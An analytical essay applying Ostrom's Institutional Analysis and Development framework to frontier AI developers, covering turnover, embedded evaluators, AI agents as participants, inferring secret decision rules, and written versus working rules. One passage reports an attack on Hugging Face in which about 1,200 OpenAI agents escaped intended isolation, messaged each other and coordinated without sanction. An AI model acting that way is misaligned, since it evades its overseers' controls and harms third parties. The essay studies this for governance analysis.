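Ostrom mostly used the IAD framework to study small communities that managed their own fisheries, forests or canals. Researchers could visit them, watch what people did and ask why. Cole (2017) suggests in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* that this may be why she wrote little about how formal law affects the rules people follow.

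A frontier developer is harder to analyze because its participants change from one observation to the next and it makes its most important decisions in meetings closed to outsiders. Analysts can account for many of the membership changes by dating their observations carefully. Secrecy is the worse problem, because a few published decisions can be consistent with many different decision rules.

### Changing membership

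Conway's *Norm Typology and the Study of Commons* quotes Ostrom's definition of participants as "decision-making entities assigned to a position". This separates the position from the person who holds it, so ordinary turnover causes no difficulty. When Christopher Stubbs became an Anthropic trustee, he entered an existing position and no rule changed. When Britain narrowed its AI institute's focus to security, the staff could stay while the rules on their work changed. SpaceX's takeover of xAI is harder to describe, because directors who oversee rockets became responsible for AI as well. An analyst has to redraw the action situation but can still fill in every element.

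An analyst who combines observations from different dates can describe an arrangement that never existed. This would happen if she took the Trust's powers from the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the list of employees who see the complete Risk Report from the July version, because Anthropic changed the two at different times.

Academic studies often have a related weakness. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023) reviewed research on systems with several overlapping centres of authority and found that most of it gave "only a brief snapshot". Organisers of a panel for IASC (2025), a conference of researchers who study shared resources, still called institutional change "important but under-studied".

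Embedded evaluators are harder to classify because they are inside the developer for some purposes and outside it for others. METR's staff inside Anthropic can read much of what Anthropic's risk teams read, but they work for METR. Since one participant can hold different positions in different action situations, an analyst can list each of them twice, as a reader of internal records and as an outside author who may dispute a redaction. The analyst also has to separate the embedded team from the rest of METR, because METR's other researchers may not see the team's work. Otherwise, the analysis would attribute to METR knowledge that most of its staff lack.

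A dated list of rules would not reveal a gradual change in loyalty. After a few months of working beside a developer's staff, an evaluator may come to share their view of which risks are worth reporting, and an engineer who moves from a developer to an evaluator may keep her old assumptions. Ostrom's framework includes shared beliefs among the attributes of the community around an action situation, but the evaluator now belongs to two communities, and her independence depends on whose standards she adopts.

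### When a participant is an AI agent

Ostrom's wording does not require a participant to be human. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies her institutional grammar to AI agents and claims that its system of rules works the same way whether an agent follows fixed instructions or is a language model. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) is more cautious, because human institutions often rely on people having a lasting identity and a reputation to protect, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent.

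Even counting the participants becomes difficult. Suppose Larkfield gives three of its committee's five seats to copies of one model. If the copies always agree, the committee effectively has three participants, one of whom has three votes and decides everything. Real copies do not always agree, because a model's answers vary between runs, but they are likely to share blind spots. Törnberg therefore warns that agreement among such agents may provide little independent evidence.

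Replacing the model makes it even harder to define the participant. If Larkfield installs a new version overnight, the seat and its powers stay the same and nobody appears to have entered or left, yet a different decision-maker now votes. The analyst can treat each version as a separate participant, so that each update counts as one leaving and another entering. But payoff rules then become hard to apply. Larkfield can cut an executive's bonus next year for what she did this year, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a version it has already replaced.

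Törnberg proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation accountable for the agents it operates, and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. The operator then becomes the participant, and the agents are closer to tools. This works well for an agent that carries out an engineer's instructions.

Standard institutional analysis works less well for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. In Ostrom's terms, they had rules-in-use that nobody at OpenAI had written. An analyst who lists only OpenAI as a participant can say who should answer for the attack, but she also needs to include the agents to explain how it happened.

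### Inferring a decision rule from outside

Even when the participants stay the same, outsiders may be unable to work out how their views become a decision. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive, head of safety and head of research each say yes or no to a release. Their answers can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. A decision rule assigns release or hold to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

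Suppose outsiders see only the cases in which all three agree. They learn that Larkfield releases a model when everybody says yes and holds it back when everybody says no. Each of the other six combinations could lead to release or refusal, so 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit. Some of these are absurd, such as a rule under which the chief executive can release a model alone but not if the head of safety agrees with her. If outsiders assume that an added yes can never turn approval into refusal, 18 rules remain.

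Those 18 describe very different companies:

- One named person decides alone (3 rules).
- Two named people must both agree (3 rules).
- Either of two named people can approve (3 rules).
- One named person has a veto but needs support from at least one colleague (3 rules).
- One named person can approve alone, and so can the other two together (3 rules).
- All three must agree, any two are enough, or any one is enough (3 rules).

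The same public record therefore fits a company whose head of safety can veto any release and a company that ignores her.

Disclosing one disagreement narrows the set. The table starts from the unanimous cases and shows how many rules remain after each further disclosure.

| What outsiders also learn | Rules that still fit | Rules that still fit if an added yes cannot cause a refusal |
|---|---|---|
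| Nothing | 64 | 18 |
| The head of safety alone objected, and Larkfield released the model | 32 | 13 |
| The head of safety alone objected, and Larkfield held the model back | 32 | 5 |
| The chief executive alone wanted a release, and Larkfield held the model back | 32 | 13 |
| The chief executive alone wanted a release, and Larkfield released the model | 32 | 5 |
| The chief executive alone wanted one release and got it, and alone opposed another and stopped it | 16 | 1 |

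The last column falls faster because one disclosure also settles other combinations. If Larkfield releases a model when only the chief executive approves, it would also do so if a colleague agreed with her. Outsiders learn more when a lone dissenter wins than when she loses, since most of the 18 rules let two people overrule one. Two disagreements can prove that the chief executive decides alone, but proving that Larkfield uses majority rule would take all six possible disagreements, because any of them could be an exception.

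The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of people. A committee of five has about 4.3 billion possible rules. Even if an added yes can never cause a refusal, 7,579 of them still fit the unanimous cases.

Real outsiders know less than this example assumes. A fourth person's opinion may matter, such as that of an investor the chief executive phones before each vote, and then the same three answers could lead to different results in different months. If colleagues settle their disagreements before the meeting, even the minutes will record only unanimous votes. Outsiders can combine two disagreements only if the same rule applied to both, which is doubtful at a company that rewrites its policy every few months.

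Outsiders know the outcomes for GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor, but not how OpenAI's advisers divided. Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 is a rare case of a visible split. Four of six directors were enough to remove him as chief executive, but people with no vote were able to reverse the decision and bring him back.

A developer could disclose more of this at little commercial cost. The sentence "The head of safety objected, and we released the model" would not help a rival build anything, unlike some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on research speed. But the head of safety might object less often if she expected her objections to be published. Publishing such disagreements a year late would reduce that pressure, and outsiders could still use them to work out the decision rule.

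### What written rules can establish

When votes are secret, analysts turn to documents. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) draws on an unusually good supply of them. It studies PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, which are free software packages for building AI models and began at Meta, Google and Baidu respectively. Outsiders can propose changes to the code, so each project publishes rules for doing so.

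The researchers collected 109 documents, split them into passages that each described one rule or arrangement, and grouped these into 17 themes. They assigned each theme to one of the seven rule types. They examined 1,754 saved revisions and set aside those that changed only wording or layout, which left 265 substantive rule changes up to the end of 2024.

Rules for everyday work, such as how to submit code and what reviewers should check, generally appeared first and changed often. Rules on who held authority and how to gain it mostly came later and changed less. About 45% of the changes refined an existing procedure. PyTorch, for example, came to expect reviewers who had requested changes to look again within 24 hours of the author's response. The projects differed most in their roles and rewards. Paddle's documents offered prize money and internships, while the other two projects mainly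 offered recognition.

All 17 themes fitted Ostrom's seven types of rule, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that the types cover the subject adequately. This is weak evidence because choice and scope rules take in whatever the other five types leave over, so any theme would have fitted.

Such a study also can't always establish when a rule began, only when it was published. PyTorch's 2019 governance document described people who already held their roles. TensorFlow's guide to one kind of review collected topics from meetings that its staff were already holding twice a week. Qiu and colleagues call this delay a "lag in public codification" and acknowledge that they may have missed practices nobody wrote down.

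Comparing rules with behaviour requires a record of the behaviour. New projects at the Apache Software Foundation leave such a record because they conduct much of their business on public mailing lists. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) compared emails from 208 of these projects with the foundation's 234 policies. Projects did not put more effort into topics with many policies, but developers described their work on those topics in words closer to the policies, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Developers can use a policy's language without obeying it, so the correlation is better evidence that the policies influence developers than that developers comply with them.

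The Apache study also shows how easily an outsider can misinterpret reporting activity. Projects that spent more effort on their reports to the foundation were less likely to succeed. Chakraborti and colleagues think this is probably because the foundation asked struggling projects to report more often. Someone who ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they report could similarly mistake good monitoring for bad conduct.

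Neither method is easy to apply to a frontier developer. An open-source project has to write down how to contribute, because strangers could not take part otherwise. A company can teach its employees in person and publish only what it wants outsiders to know. Anyone can read how TensorFlow's maintainers review code, but not how Google DeepMind's safety council reaches a decision. The nearest equivalent of Apache's mailing lists would be a developer's internal messages, and even OpenAI's embedded assessors reportedly cannot read its Slack.

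### How formal rules relate to working rules

Documents may still greatly affect what happens inside a company. Cole objects that Ostrom carefully classified rules by what they do but left their origin "something of a black box", without explaining how a law becomes a rule people follow. He distinguishes three relations between formal law and what he calls working rules.

Sometimes the written rule and the rule people apply are the same. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of 35 for the president, and nobody can plausibly interpret that to admit a 30-year-old. The rule that attaches 50.1% of votes to the Anthropic founders' share is probably of this kind, since whoever counts the votes will apply the written figure.

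In other cases the working rule combines a law with a social norm. Most American motorists drive about five miles an hour above the speed limit, so predicting their speed requires knowing the limit. A police officer can still fine a driver for going three miles an hour over the limit, and a court will uphold the fine.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed may have been in a similar position to that driver. If their account is right, they followed the usual practice and the company enforced a stricter rule.

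A formal rule can also have no effect on the working rule. In Shasta County, California, the law on who had to pay for fencing in cattle differed between districts. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that hardly anyone followed either version and even local lawyers did not know the law. Neighbours shared the costs because they thought good neighbours should.

Changing a written rule can help show whether it affects what people do. Larkfield's policy gives the evaluator ten days, but she usually gets four. If the company raises the written figure to twenty and she then gets eight, the policy affects how much time she gets, even though nobody obeys it. If she still gets four, it probably doesn't. Outsiders can look for such effects whenever a developer revises its policy, but an accident may have caused both the revision and the new behaviour.

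Cole thinks nobody has studied enough cases to say how common each relation between law and norms is, and he does not conclude that norms are more important than law.

### Replies to the criticisms

Defenders of the framework can say that critics sometimes expect too much of it. Cole describes it as "neither a theory nor a model", so nobody should expect it to predict how a committee will vote. It works more like a checklist. An analyst who goes through the seven rule types for OpenAI will notice, for example, that no public rule specifies who can order a pause in training. This is a good defence, but if the framework makes no predictions, a completed table only describes the company, and the analyst still has to explain why it behaves as it does.

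In *Networks of Adjacent Action Situations in Polycentric Governance*, McGinnis (2011) addresses change by treating an action situation as a game whose players can also change the rules, and by linking situations when the outcome of one affects the conditions of another. Polski and Ostrom, in *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, give an example from American banking. Before 1994, banks could open branches across state lines only if the states permitted it. Bankers could not change this rule in their daily business, but they could hire lobbyists, and Congress eventually changed the law.

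Similarly, the decision in 2026 to create a founders' share at Anthropic changed who could win later elections to its board. Cole, Epstein and McGinnis recommend starting with one or a few situations, learning how higher-level choices shaped them, and then asking how people have changed those conditions or might change them.

Linking situations answers the objection that the framework is static, but the analyst still needs evidence for every link, and there can be too many links to manage. Polski and Ostrom count ten federal agencies and a hundred state commissions in American financial regulation, and advise analysts to keep narrowing the question. Linking situations also does not settle whether an updated model is a new participant.

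Secrecy may also be temporary. Court proceedings featured prominently in Ostrom's early work on groundwater in California. Court records are especially useful for identifying decision rules because they usually document a disagreement. If California's case against OpenAI reaches trial, the evidence may show who objected to a decision and whether the company went ahead anyway. But that evidence would mostly concern decisions that turned out badly, and OpenAI may handle routine releases differently.

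Interviews can fill some of the remaining gaps. Polski and Ostrom ask what each rule is, where it comes from, who follows it and why, and who does not. Former employees can answer some of these questions, though they may be bitter, out of date or bound by confidentiality. Current employees know more but have more to lose by talking. Even a partial answer helps. Polski and Ostrom point out that an analyst can sometimes rule out patterns when she cannot predict which one will occur. At Larkfield, learning that a lone dissenter once prevailed would rule out 13 of the 18 remaining rules.

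Other critics think better evidence would not be enough. Luke Whaley describes how scholars in anthropology, sociology and development studies challenged several core assumptions of research on shared resources. They gave more weight to power and to what rules mean to the people who live under them. *Toward Making Power more Explicit in the IADF* describes the framework as extremely effective for studying complex problems, but argues that a wider range of theories of power would enrich it.

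The OpenAI dismissals support this criticism. If staff are now afraid to talk to third parties, as Tomek Korbak reported, evaluators will learn less from them even if the company's policies haven't changed. An analyst could record the fear as a new expectation of punishment that discourages staff from talking, but she would not discover it from a list of written rules.

### What other approaches add

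Principal-agent theory can supply predictions that the framework lacks. It concerns cases where one party, the principal, delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. The Ostrom Workshop's *Subject bibliography on Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) Framework* includes a principal-agent study of Indian shepherds and their leaders, so researchers have already used the two together.

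Suppose Larkfield's board wants thorough testing but cannot observe it. Thorough tests delay the launch and cost the chief executive a $400,000 bonus. A serious fault comes to light after 2% of releases with thorough tests and 10% of releases with hasty ones, and the board penalises her each time one does. If she cares only about money, she will test thoroughly only if the penalty exceeds $400,000 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = $5 million. If the company hides half of these faults, the penalty has to exceed $10 million.

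An analyst using only the IAD framework would record the bonus and the penalty. Principal-agent theory also lets her work out whether the penalty is large enough and see that better detection would allow a smaller one.

Principal-agent theory works best when the principal and the agent are different people with known interests. At OpenAI, almost every director of the Foundation also sat on the board that the Foundation was supposed to control. With METR, it is unclear who the principal is, because METR has its own board and funders, publishes for the public and depends on Anthropic for access. An analyst has to decide whose interests METR should serve before applying the theory, and people who disagree about embedded evaluation often disagree about that.

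The institutional grammar is more useful for finding gaps in a policy's wording. Brady and colleagues advise researchers to check their work by restating each rule in the active voice, starting with whoever has to act. An analyst who does this with OpenAI's statement that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" has to leave blanks for who asks for the review and when.

Brady and colleagues' manual lets researchers infer the actor when a rule doesn't name one, and by default it treats a rule without conditions as applying at all times. For a developer's safety policy, it is better to leave these gaps blank, because a gap may be where an executive has discretion. The manual also separates rules that govern what people do from statements that only create something. For example, "There is a Safety Advisory Group" creates a body without obliging anyone to consult it.

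Conway suggests borrowing from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined each legal position by the matching position someone else holds. If one person has a right, someone else has a duty to honor it, but a privilege creates no such duty. In Hohfeld's terms, Transluce has a privilege to ask OpenAI for more records but no right to receive them. This distinction is easy to miss in a contract that lists what an evaluator "may" do.

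### A practical record for an analyst

An analyst can record what she knows in a table with columns for the rule, its source, its date and her confidence in it. Each rule should name who acts. The written rule and the practice should have separate rows, because she may be sure of only one. The date column should give the date of the source and, if she knows it, the period in which the rule applied. The confidence column should include the reason for her confidence and, where possible, an observation that would change her mind.

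| Rule | Source | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written: the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors | Anthropic's prospectus | October 2026 | High, because a false statement could have legal consequences |
| Written: OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on a release | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 | Medium, because a newer version may have replaced it |
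| Practice: who decided to release Astra and shelve its successor | OpenAI's statements and press interviews | September to November 2026 | Low; evidence of an overruled objection would help |
| Written: Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who is not on the approved list | Press reports | November 2026 | Medium, because the full contract is not public |
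| Written: how the Frontier Model Forum's board breaks a tie | No public source known | Late 2026 | None |

When a rule changes, the analyst should add a row and put an end date on the old one. She can then see which disagreements took place under the same rule and combine only those. For a decision that involves AI agents, the row should also name their operator and model version. Rows without an answer are worth keeping, because a later reader who finds no row on how the Forum breaks a tie might assume that it has an ordinary majority rule.
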